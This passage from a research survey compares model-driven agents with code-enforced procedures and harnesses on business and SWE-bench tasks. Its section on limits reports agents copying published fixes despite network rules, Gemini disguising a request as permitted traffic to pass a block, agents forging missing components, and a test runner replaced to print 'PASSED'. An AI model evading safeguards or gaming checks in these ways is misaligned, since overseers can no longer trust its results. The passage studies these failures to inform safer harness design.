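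|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution in one response | Model | The rules and starting position, plus its own reasoning | Model | Model, up to a token cap |
| Program written by the model | Model, by writing the program | The request for a program | Model, in the program | Code, when the program ends |
| Restarting from the latest position | Model, using a strategy from people | Code: the latest position | Model | Model for each call, code for the run |
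| MAKER | People, through a rule that the model applies | Code: the position, the last move and the rule | Code, by vote | Code, after the last move |
| LEAD | People, through a strategy that the model applies | Code: one position per call | Code, by agreement or by a vote among forecasts | Code, after the last move |

Other remedies may take less computation than LEAD. The hard moves differ from model to model, so a vote among different models might correct a mistake that one of them keeps repeating. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers, as the disks are numbered, so that a missing one is easier to spot. They have not tested this. If it worked, a person could get much of LEAD's benefit by making a small change to the notation, without the millions of extra tokens LEAD uses.

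## Business procedures given whole or one step at a time

MAKER could give a model one move at a time because every move in Towers of Hanoi has the same form. The steps in a company's written procedures, such as those for checking a new business customer or classifying dangerous goods, call for different tools and judgements. A company can put a whole procedure in a model's instructions or have software release it one step at a time. Schabert and Peters compared these arrangements in 15,475 trials, using the same wording in both.

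Schabert and Peters took their tasks from 13 of the business domains in *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), including patient intake and aircraft inspection. Industry experts drafted the benchmark's procedures, a model generated the tools, data and correct answers, and people checked the results. Schabert and Peters tested one small open-weight model, Ministral 3 8B, and three much larger ones, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model tried each task once under each arrangement.

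### One business verification under both arrangements

One of the procedures, described in an earlier version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025), is for verifying a business before dealing with it. The model has eight tools for looking up registration, licences, tax identity, ownership and sanctioned individuals. After these checks, it approves the business, escalates the case to a person, or marks it as awaiting information.

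A hypothetical applicant, Northgate Imports, has a credible website, an offshore address and an owner on a sanctions list. If the model's instructions contain the whole procedure, it can read every step before it starts. It might call each tool in order and find the sanctions match. Or it might instead notice the offshore address in the application and escalate the case immediately, which would be the right answer but reached without checking the sanctions list.

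With step-by-step delivery, the model starts with only the applicant's details, the tools and an instruction to call a server. The server releases each step after the model has reported on the previous one. *sop-mcp*, a server freely available on PyPI, works the same way. The model does not receive the rule for choosing a final status until it has reported on the earlier steps. The server controls the order of the steps but does not check that the model did the work it reported.

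Schabert and Peters used their adherence test to find answers reached by a shortcut. A run is adherent if it calls at least half of the expected tools, and a correct answer from an adherent run is grounded. If a task has eight expected tools, a correct answer is grounded when the run called five of them and ungrounded when it called three, but raw accuracy counts both.

The table gives the number of correct answers on the 90 business verifications.

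| Model | Whole procedure: correct | Whole procedure: grounded | One step at a time: correct | One step at a time: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 28 | 39 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 37 | 54 | 54 |

When the models were given the whole procedure, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded. Releasing one step at a time almost eliminated these answers, and three of the four models gave a larger number of grounded correct answers. But every model got fewer answers right in total, and DeepSeek's total fell by half.

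A conflict between the procedure and the answer key may partly explain the low scores with step-by-step delivery. In the benchmark's published version, the last step requires escalation if any check raises a concern. The answer key marks 34 of the 90 businesses as awaiting information, even though all 34 are suspected shell companies. It seems to follow an unwritten rule that doubts about a business's basic profile take priority. A model that always applied the last step as written could therefore get at most 56 answers right. All four models scored below 56 with step-by-step delivery, and three scored above it with the whole text. This explanation is uncertain because Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures before testing and may have removed the conflict.

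### Results across the domains

The next table gives percentages for 12 domains, first for the whole procedure and then for step-by-step delivery. Schabert and Peters left out video annotation because it branches too widely for their measure of adherence. The last column is the share of adherent runs that called tools in the most common order for their domain.

| Model | Adherent runs | Grounded accuracy | Raw accuracy | Most common path |
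|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 → 95 | 61.0 → 67.5 | 65.5 → 67.8 | 53 → 58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 → 97 | 78.6 → 79.0 | 81.7 → 79.2 | 65 → 78 |
| GLM 5 | 92 → 99 | 84.8 → 82.0 | 86.9 → 82.2 | 70 → 77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 → 99 | 85.5 → 83.8 | 87.8 → 84.0 | 74 → 79 |

Adherence rose for every model by more than chance would explain. Ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.3% or less.

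Runs also became more alike when models received one step at a time, though the change was statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM used six sequences of tools with the whole procedure and only one with single steps. Ministral followed the steps more often but used a greater variety of sequences than it did with the whole procedure. These figures compare different tasks within a domain, so they do not show whether a model would repeat its sequence on the same task.

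Ministral's grounded accuracy rose with single steps because the model followed the procedure more often. Grounded accuracy is the share of runs that followed the procedure (adherent runs) multiplied by the accuracy of those runs. For Ministral, it was 0.759 × 0.804 = 0.610 with the whole text and 0.947 × 0.712 = 0.674 with single steps. The small model could carry out most steps but often failed to work out their order from a long document. Accuracy among adherent runs fell, which Schabert and Peters attribute to harder cases that the model would previously have abandoned or answered by a shortcut.

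Grounded answers rose by 6.5 percentage points but ungrounded ones fell by 4.2, so raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. Much of the gain in grounded answers came from one domain, a fraud procedure called traffic spoofing detection, where Ministral's grounded accuracy rose from 6% to 64%. Ministral's average gain, with every domain weighted equally, is about 6 points, but only 1.4 without that procedure.

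The larger models already followed the procedure in most runs, so they had less to gain. DeepSeek's raw accuracy fell because it lost ungrounded answers and gained few grounded ones. GLM and Kimi lost some grounded answers too. Kimi's loss could be due to chance, and GLM's becomes a small gain if every domain counts equally. Losing ungrounded answers does not hurt a company that must prove it checked a sanctions list, because it cannot use a correct guess. A company sorting routine emails might prefer to keep the extra accuracy.

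Releasing one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as giving the whole procedure, because every call included the conversation so far and the experiment did not use caching. Ministral was still inexpensive with this method. At the listed prices, 1,000 tasks run one step at a time on Ministral would cost about $10 and produce 675 grounded answers, while Kimi with the whole procedure would cost about $21 and produce 855.

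### Procedures that branch

The largest losses came in procedures where a decision depends on several conditions. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy fell by 21.6 points in video classification and by 14 points in the harder of two procedures for detecting abuse of referral schemes. It fell by about 6 points in the easier version, which has three possible outcomes instead of seven. A model given one step at a time has to choose a branch without seeing later exceptions, which a model with the whole text can check first.

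A pilot run of a customer service procedure shows how giving a model one step at a time can go wrong. Two steps set out when to mark a problem as resolved and when to escalate it. The test for escalation came first, so the model escalated cases before it reached the test for resolution. Step-by-step delivery scored 14 points lower than giving the model the whole text. An automated agent read the records of the failed steps and put the resolution test first, which took less than a minute and reduced the gap to 4 points.

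*SOP-Maze*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, distinguishes business tasks with many options from those with deep, branching logic. A choice among many options can fit in a single step, but a decision that depends on several earlier branches may need information from steps the model has not yet received.

Software can also choose which branch of a procedure to follow. In Schabert and Peters' experiment, the server released the steps in a set order and left the model to apply any conditions. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which code uses each tool's result to choose the next step. If a loan applicant's risk level is acceptable, for example, the code moves to the step for that result. The code then replaces the previous instructions and gives the model only the new step's tools.

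They compared this with putting the whole procedure in the prompt, on 703 simulated customer conversations about loans, online shopping and telecommunications. A conversation scored zero if the model missed a tool call, added one or made calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, the score was the share of correct details in the calls. All four models scored higher when code chose the branch. OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from an average of 0.56 to 0.72, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 0.44 to 0.65.

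When nothing went wrong, GPT-4o scored 0.87 whether it had the whole procedure or code gave it one step at a time. When a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with the whole procedure and 0.86 with code. When the customer could not supply a required detail, the scores were 0.31 and 0.53. Models with the whole procedure tended to continue after a failure, while the system with code stopped. The models tested are old, and the score measures whether they followed the procedure, not whether customers got what they needed. Still, the result suggests that much of the value of enforcing the steps in code comes from cases that a demonstration would not include.

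### Limits of the comparison

Schabert and Peters' experiment may not show all of this value, because its simulated tools return stored results and never time out or change format the way a company's real systems might.

Step-by-step delivery also changed several things at once, and Schabert and Peters did not test them separately. The model received shorter instructions, could not look ahead and was given added guidance, such as to treat an empty result from a tool as a success. A server that presented short steps but let the model open any of them might have produced the same gains.

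For both arrangements, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures to mark requirements with words such as MUST and MAY, name the tool for each step, and spell out thresholds and exceptions. In a separate test with DeepSeek, this rewriting raised raw accuracy from 61% to 83% with the whole text in the prompt, a much larger change than step-by-step delivery produced for any model. It also raised the ungrounded share of correct answers from 0.3% to 5.1%, perhaps because clearer rules make it easier to infer an answer without the tools. Schabert and Peters did not test step-by-step delivery of the original procedures.

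They debugged the procedures on the same tasks they later used to produce the results, and looked for errors only in records from step-by-step runs. This may have favoured the step-by-step arrangement. However, they reran every task in a domain after correcting its procedure.

The gain in adherence also depends on the lenient threshold. If a run must call every expected tool to count as adherent, step-by-step delivery lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. However, the benchmark does not list the tools each task requires, so the expected tools have to be inferred. Schabert and Peters found that step-by-step delivery looked worse when the list came from correct runs with the whole text, and better when it came from correct step-by-step runs. The evidence that single steps reduce shortcuts is therefore strong for Ministral but depends on the measure for the larger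 models.

### The argument for writing the order in code

*LLM-as-Code* (June 2026) argues for enforcement in general. It separates work that must run exactly as specified, such as loops and required checks, from work that calls for judgement, such as summarizing a document. Programming languages already handle the exact work reliably, so giving it to a model adds a chance of error without any benefit. Small error rates per step compound, as in the long puzzles. Only code can guarantee that a step runs, since a better model just makes errors rarer.

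The paper also applies this to written rules. A coding agent might have twenty or more, such as rules for naming files and running tests before sharing changes. Each new rule leaves less of the model's attention for the others. According to the paper, the first rules a model tends to stop following are those about the order of steps, because they require it to keep track of the current stage.

This proposal goes further than Schabert and Peters' server. In their experiment the model still had to call the sanctions tool. If code called it instead, no completed run could omit the search. Kimi called fewer than half of the expected tools in 5.5% of runs with the whole procedure in the prompt, and in 1.3% with single steps. For a company that makes 100,000 checks a year, these rates would mean 5,500 and 1,300 inadequate runs. Stronger models may narrow the gap between the two methods, since single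 steps raised adherence by 19 points for Ministral and only 4 for Kimi, but even a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that the model will run the search every time.

Enforcement also need not make every call longer. In the paper's design, each call receives the full context of its own task but only a summary of any finished subtask, so the length of its input depends on how deeply the tasks are nested, not on how many steps have run. This would avoid much of the repeated text that made step-by-step delivery expensive, but a summary might omit a fact needed later.

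The program can still let the model choose the next stage or explore within a limited number of steps. *LLM-as-Code* accepts that a model may be better suited to directing open-ended research or brainstorming, where nobody knows the structure in advance.

Its main experiment used OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run inside a program that controlled the loop, completed 93.5% of browser tasks and 80% of tasks across several applications. The same model scored 78.5% and 60.2% on the public leaderboard. The program had a limit of 15 steps, while the leaderboard entry had a limit of 100. The experiment covered only three of the benchmark's domains. It also does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because the two systems may have differed in more than what controlled the loop.

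### When the model makes no consequential decision

Code that fixes the order of steps may still accept whatever the model concludes within them. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering and safety-critical operations in which the language model "makes no consequential decision". The language model translates a person's request into formal records and helps people review evidence. Smaller learned models propose actions, a rules engine can block any proposal that breaks a hard limit, and a validated physical calculation determines the final decision.

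Suppose a satellite might hit a piece of debris. A learned model could suggest a manoeuvre, and the rules engine would check it against limits such as the available fuel. Established orbital calculations would then confirm whether the new path was safe. The learned model's confidence would not count as confirmation, because a model can be confident but wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and a second language model might make the same mistakes.

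GURU prepared simulations of airflow around aircraft shapes it had not seen. The share that converged, or settled on a stable solution, rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. Convergence is necessary but does not prove that a simulation matches reality. In a test of predicting collision risk in orbit, a learned model combined with validated orbital calculations scored higher than fine-tuned language models. Grosvenor and colleagues therefore argue that withholding authority from the language model need not reduce accuracy. Their applications vary in maturity, and parts of the proposed reactor control system remain research goals.

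The design needs a reliable reference to make the decision. Code can check whether Northgate's licence has expired or its owner's name is on a list, but no equation can determine whether its website looks suspicious. The language model also still has some influence, because if it mistranslates the user's request, every later check could test the wrong thing. In GURU, people approve consequential actions and can override the system.

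| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole procedure in the prompt | Model, advised by the procedure | The whole procedure, plus what the model looks up | Model | Model |
| Server releasing single steps | Server, in an order people set | Server for instructions, model for tool results | Model, by reporting each step | Server, after the last step |
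| Code choosing the branch | Code, from tool results | Code: one step and its tools | Code for branch conditions, model within a step | Code, at the end of a branch |
| *LLM-as-Code* | Code, sometimes using the model's judgement | Code, with summaries of finished work | Code, using tests or the model's judgement | Code |
| GURU | Learned models propose, rules engine can veto | Software, through formal records | Validated calculation | Software, with human override |

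### Mistakes in the procedure

An enforced procedure repeats its author's mistakes every time it runs. Schabert and Peters compare it to a strict checklist, which makes workers more consistent but less able to catch errors in the checklist.

One example is a procedure for inspecting warehouse packages, which was excluded from the paper's main results. One tool was supposed to check whether a package's barcode matched the order, but a programming error made it report a match whenever the purchase order number was even. Its result disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 test cases. Given one step at a time, DeepSeek trusted the tool and got 45% of its answers right. Given the whole procedure, it got 57% right by ignoring the tool and reading the correct barcode result in the input data.

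The shortcut gave better answers but hid the fault. The step-by-step records exposed it, because they showed that the model had followed the procedure correctly and still got the wrong result. Once someone corrects such a fault, the correction applies to every later run. However, Schabert and Peters knew something was wrong because they had an answer key. An auditor with only the records would have seen complete runs and might have approved them all.

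A model that cannot depart from a procedure could still report a problem with it. The server on PyPI includes a tool for recording suggested improvements, so the model could flag the barcode conflict while continuing to follow the steps. That would help only if the model noticed the conflict and someone at the company read the report.

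## Software repair with more or less code around the model

A company can write out the steps for checking a new customer because most cases are similar. Software faults vary more, and a programmer rarely knows at the start which of several hundred files contains the mistake. But repairs are easy to score, because running tests on the changed code shows whether the fault has gone. Researchers have therefore used repairs to compare harnesses ranging from a strict pipeline to a short loop that only runs the model's commands.

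Most of these comparisons use SWE-bench or a successor. SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and report faults. An agent receives a fault report, called an issue, and the project's code from before the fix. It returns a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests the agent has not seen. Tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and correct tests.

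The tests can also be at fault. One task in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, involved listing the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but the instructions did not mention removing the ending from "Sample.app", and no agent passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks for this and other defects. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version.

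### A pipeline, a short loop and fuller harnesses

Agents in 2024 could take 30 or 40 turns over one repair, and an early mistake could mislead every later step. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, therefore built a fixed pipeline in which the model never chooses the next action:

1. Code shows the model the project's file names, and the model picks the files most likely to need changes. A search by meaning adds more.
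2. Code shows an outline of those files. The model picks the parts to read in full, then the places to edit.
3. The model writes several candidate patches.
4. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the fault. Code runs them on the unrepaired program and keeps the best one.
5. Code runs that test and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks them and submits the top one.

Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 faults (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set, for about $0.70 an issue. No open-source agent at the time fixed as many. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that if every patch fails the tests, Agentless has no step for reconsidering where the fault is.

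The SWE-bench team's mini-swe-agent puts little code around the model. Its central loop is about 100 lines long, gives the model only a tool for running terminal commands, and never shortens the conversation history. It has scored more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified.

Fuller harnesses such as Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode keep the loop and add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, lengthy standing instructions, and a routine that condenses the history when it grows too long. Liu and Han (2026) found in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every model call take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

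In all three, the model still chooses each step and decides when the repair is finished. Comparing them tests how much help the model needs, but not whether software should make those decisions instead, as it does in Agentless.

### Whether models will make the code unnecessary

The makers of mini-SWE-agent put a lot of work into special tools for an earlier agent in 2024, but concluded a year later that better models no longer needed much of it. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, generalizes from this experience, arguing that models keep absorbing the harness into their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and that engineers keep deleting the code this makes redundant. Part of Agentless has also moved into model training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses the repair stage of a simplified version of the pipeline as a reinforcement learning exercise to make the model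 better at writing patches.

The claim has its roots in Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds progress back, and that breakthroughs come from general methods that use more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, for example, relied on massive search, while most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Agentless encodes a programmer's understanding of how to track down a fault, so Sutton's argument suggests that a sufficiently trained model will do better without that built-in knowledge.

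Sutton's two general methods are learning and search, and a harness that generates many patches and tests each one uses search, so not all code around a model is suspect. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Alex Zhang (2026) bets that future language models will be scaffolds, built from a network that can call itself. Zhang concedes that the usual view, that only work on the network itself would last, was a good bet for years.

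Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue the opposing claim that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They argue that recovery from errors depends on the harness because the harness fills the model's context, and they add that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. Their point about recovery establishes that a model needs some harness, but a hundred-line loop that returns the output of every command may be enough.

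Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also expect harnesses to stay important. In public leaderboard data, they found that the choice of harness explained more of the variation in accuracy at a given price than the choice of model. Most of their comparisons used the same general-purpose harness as the baseline for harnesses designed for a single benchmark, so the result depends heavily on how good that general-purpose harness was.

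### Changing only the harness

Zhang and colleagues collected cases in which the same model's score changed greatly with the software around it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small version of SWE-bench Verified in one harness and 34% in another. Some large gains came from less code. When the software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

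These figures may partly reflect how carefully each harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved harness condensed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

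| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The paper compares the effects of the harness and the model by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's scores in the three harnesses average 58.2, and their squared distances from that mean are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, which gives a variance of 29.6. The variance between harnesses averages 18.5 across the models, while the variance between models in the same harness averages 2.4. By this measure, the harness matters 7.8 times as much as the model.

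Squaring exaggerates this ratio. In percentage points, the spread across harnesses is about 2.8 times the spread across models. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues chose three models for being close together on a leaderboard and three harnesses for being different. Three nearly identical models would have produced an even higher ratio. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are better evidence that added checks can help.

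Dan and colleagues used a different setup and got the opposite ranking, with the model mattering more than the harness. They ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in three harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Most of the rest was unexplained. The shares are small partly because most attempts succeeded, but the model's share was still nine times the harness's. GLM-5.3's score differed by 0.9 points between its best and worst harness, Kimi K3's by 1.7, and that of Inkling, the weakest of the three models, by 7.5.

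That pattern fits the absorption claim, and so do older leaderboard results that *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands, a fuller harness, scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, it led by 5.5 points. Higher scores leave less room for improvement, but this does not fully explain the change, because the lead also shrank as a share of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed, from 29% to 16%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists a lead of only 2 points for Google's own harness over mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro.

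Hu and colleagues then ran ten open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. OpenCode's lead fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 (8 tasks) with the strongest. With DeepSeek's models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and 0.6 points for the strongest.

The trend reversed on ProgramBench, where an agent rebuilds a whole program from scratch by observing the original's behavior. Only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode there, by 7 to 9 points. In one task, the strongest Qwen model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and its version passed 25% of the tests. In a harness that Hu and colleagues built, with file tools and specialized subagents, the same model ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. Condensing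 the history cut input tokens by more than half but lowered scores by 4 to 5 points, probably because it discarded requirements that the model needed later.

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models specifically on the kind of repair that SWE-bench tests. If so, models have learned to do what the harness did for that kind of repair, but they may not have learned to do it for less familiar tasks.

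### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Many harness comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, although results vary from run to run. Liu and Han measured this variation by repeating runs with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, without internet access.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically flipped 13% of results between pass and fail. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. No harness consistently led across the seven models. Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, where eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a gap of more than 5 points between harnesses.

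Some pairings differed by more. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it does not resume a reply that reaches the length limit. Replies reached the limit in 34 attempts, and 33 of those attempts failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the easier ones.

The performance of the strongest models can also depend on the harness they are paired with. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested five models on 63 difficult command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 57% of them in OpenHands but only 30% in Pi, which has few features. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi. Models did not reliably do best in their own developer's harness. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports a similar result on 53 tasks about running AI models in production. GPT-5.6 Sol and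 Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Token use and cost often differ more between harnesses than scores do. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and scored 96.0%, while in mini-SWE-agent it used 2.6 million and scored 97.5%. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in another harness, where it solved fewer tasks. In Liu and Han's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent added the least to each call but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

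*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a much larger gap, with OpenCode using 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. That figure may not be reliable, because it implies that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is very little for a loop that resends its history. The harnesses may count tokens differently.

The record of failures is more useful than the pass rates, which differed by at most 8 points. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, OpenHands more often submitted a plausible patch that failed the tests, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A programmer checking the results would need to read OpenHands' patches more carefully, although it scored as well as OpenCode.

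### Sending a patch back for another try

None of these loops lets software decide whether a repair is acceptable. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) tests a process that does. The paper presents a language for specifying how people and agents should divide software work, including which checks nobody may skip. The main experiment uses only one such check.

All the agents ran in OpenCode. Some received only the issue. Others also received written advice to make the smallest change that fixes the fault and leave unrelated files alone. In the executed process, a second model checked the finished patch for the same qualities, and code sent an unsuitable patch back for another try, up to four times. The check covered the patch's size and location and ran no tests. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

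| Model | Tasks | Issue only | Written advice | Executed process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first sample | 94 | 59.6 | 55.3 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, second sample | 96 | 49.0 | 53.1 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, third sample | 191 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first sample | 98 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 | 9.1 | 19.2 | 14.1 |

Written advice made no clear difference to the DeepSeek models, but enforcing the same advice did. Flash, the cheaper model, solved 59.6% of 94 tasks alone and 69.1% with the enforced process. Pro, the more expensive model, solved 48.9% of the same tasks alone. Prifti and colleagues emphasize the 20-point gap between Flash with the process and Pro without it, but more than half of that gap was there without the process, and Flash's own gain on this sample could be due to chance. The process clearly helped Flash on the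 other two samples, and it helped Pro even more.

A simple loop without the new language did almost as well, at 59.7% against 60.7% when Prifti and colleagues scored the third sample again. The benefit therefore comes from checking and retrying. They did not test agents that got the same number of extra tries without criticism, so the comparison lacks the equal budgets that Tran and Kiela used for multi-hop questions. There was also a lot of room for improvement, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenCode without such a process in Liu and Han's tests later that year.

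The much weaker GPT-OSS-20B did not clearly gain from the process, although the written advice helped it. It used every retry on 47 of the 99 tasks. Retrying helps only if the model can sometimes solve the task, and this model mostly replaced empty answers with wrong ones. By contrast, the small model that gained from enforced steps in Schabert and Peters' business procedures could already carry out most of them.

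| Arrangement | What to do next | What information the model sees | Which results to accept | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Code | Code, using the model's choice of files | Code, by running tests | Code, after ranking the patches |
| mini-SWE-agent | Model | Model, through its commands | Model | Model, up to a cap |
| Claude Code or OpenCode | Model | Model, with history that code condenses | Model | Model, up to a cap |
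| Prifti and colleagues' process | Model within a try, code between tries | Model, plus the checker's criticism | A second model, through a compulsory check | Code, after approval or the last retry |

### Why the studies disagree

The results conflict less than the two general claims do, because the studies varied different things.

| Study | Harnesses compared | Difference between best and worst for one model |
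|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Three working loops | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | A bare loop up to one with checks and recovery | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Li and colleagues | Four general harnesses, on hard command-line tasks | 6 to 27 points |

A competent model can do most familiar repairs with a simple loop that gives it a terminal and reliably returns the results, and further tools add little. But the code around the model, called the harness, can still lower the score considerably if it hides errors, cuts off replies or has no way to recover. How important the harness seems therefore depends on whether the comparison includes one that is poor or suits the model badly.

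How much a fuller harness helps depends on how strong the model is relative to the task. A very weak model cannot use the extra help and a strong one may not need it, so models in between benefit most. The harder the task, the stronger those models are. This would explain why fuller harnesses are losing their advantage on SWE-bench repairs but still help the best models build whole programs.

It also matters whether the added code gives the model information it would not otherwise get. Agentless runs tests on every candidate, which was valuable when models often did not do so themselves. In Dan and colleagues' runs, testing after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success for all three models. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 already spent at least 30% of their time on testing and similar checks in every harness, so requiring them to test would often be redundant. Prifti and colleagues instead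 added a second opinion and more tries. Their gain is compatible with Liu and Han's finding that a change like replacing Claude Code with OpenCode usually matters no more than a rerun, because such a replacement adds neither.

### Limits that better models do not replace

Some code in a harness, such as tools, retries and criticism, is meant to help the model solve more tasks. Other code restricts what the model may do, whether or not the restriction improves the score. Sutton's argument does not apply to these restrictions. A block on internet access, for example, is not based on a human theory of how to repair software, so a better repair method does not make it obsolete.

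SWE-bench tasks need a block on network access because the real fix is usually public. Liu and Han discarded early runs after finding that 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the fix. During development of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a leading model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those when it could not reach GitHub. The final version of the benchmark lets the agent contact only the model that runs it. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside software as permitted traffic, and the block stopped that request too.

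Dan and colleagues also began enforcing a rule against editing the tests, which had previously been only an instruction to the agents. Code now undoes any changes to the test files before grading, so the result no longer depends on whether the model followed the instruction.

Training could make violations rarer, and in that sense models may absorb some limits too, but operators would still have no guarantee against violations. Greater skill can also make limits more necessary. Some agents that could not download a missing component forged one outside the patch, which takes considerable knowledge of how the software works. McAteer counts permissions and guardrails as part of the harness, and expects the harness code that remains to serve human attention more than the model. A requirement that a person review code before its release would belong in that remaining part of the harness.

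Prifti and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure the value of such limits poorly because they count a halted run as a failure. Suppose an agent writes 80 correct patches and 20 wrong ones, and a compulsory check stops 15 of the wrong ones. Users receive 5 faulty patches instead of 20, but the benchmark score stays at 80%. If the check also stops 2 correct patches, the score falls to 78%, though many companies would accept that trade.

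Limits can also do harm. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and this rule ended 55 runs in Li and colleagues' tests. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command with a required part missing. On one of these tasks, it had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design succeeded in two other harnesses. The lack of a limit also caused problems. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. A time limit would have restricted the model but also let it know that something was wrong, so a single line of code can make a model more capable even as it enforces a limit.

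A limit also has to be one the agent can't alter. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the container where the agent had worked. Dan and colleagues found that a script could get full marks without repairing anything, by replacing the test runner with a program that prints "PASSED". Their version copies the patch into a clean container and runs the tests there.

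## Simulating societies and physical systems

Researchers usually simulate a society to learn what would happen under conditions nobody has observed, such as a new housing policy. They therefore have no equivalent of the hidden tests that can show whether a software repair works. Whether people can trust the result depends on the steps that led to it and on who or what decided those steps.

A social simulation must specify how each simulated person acts, what effect the action has, and in what order events happen. The order can change the outcome even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose two neighbouring families each want to leave because of the other. If they decide in turn, the second may stay once the first has left, but if they decide at the same moment, both leave.

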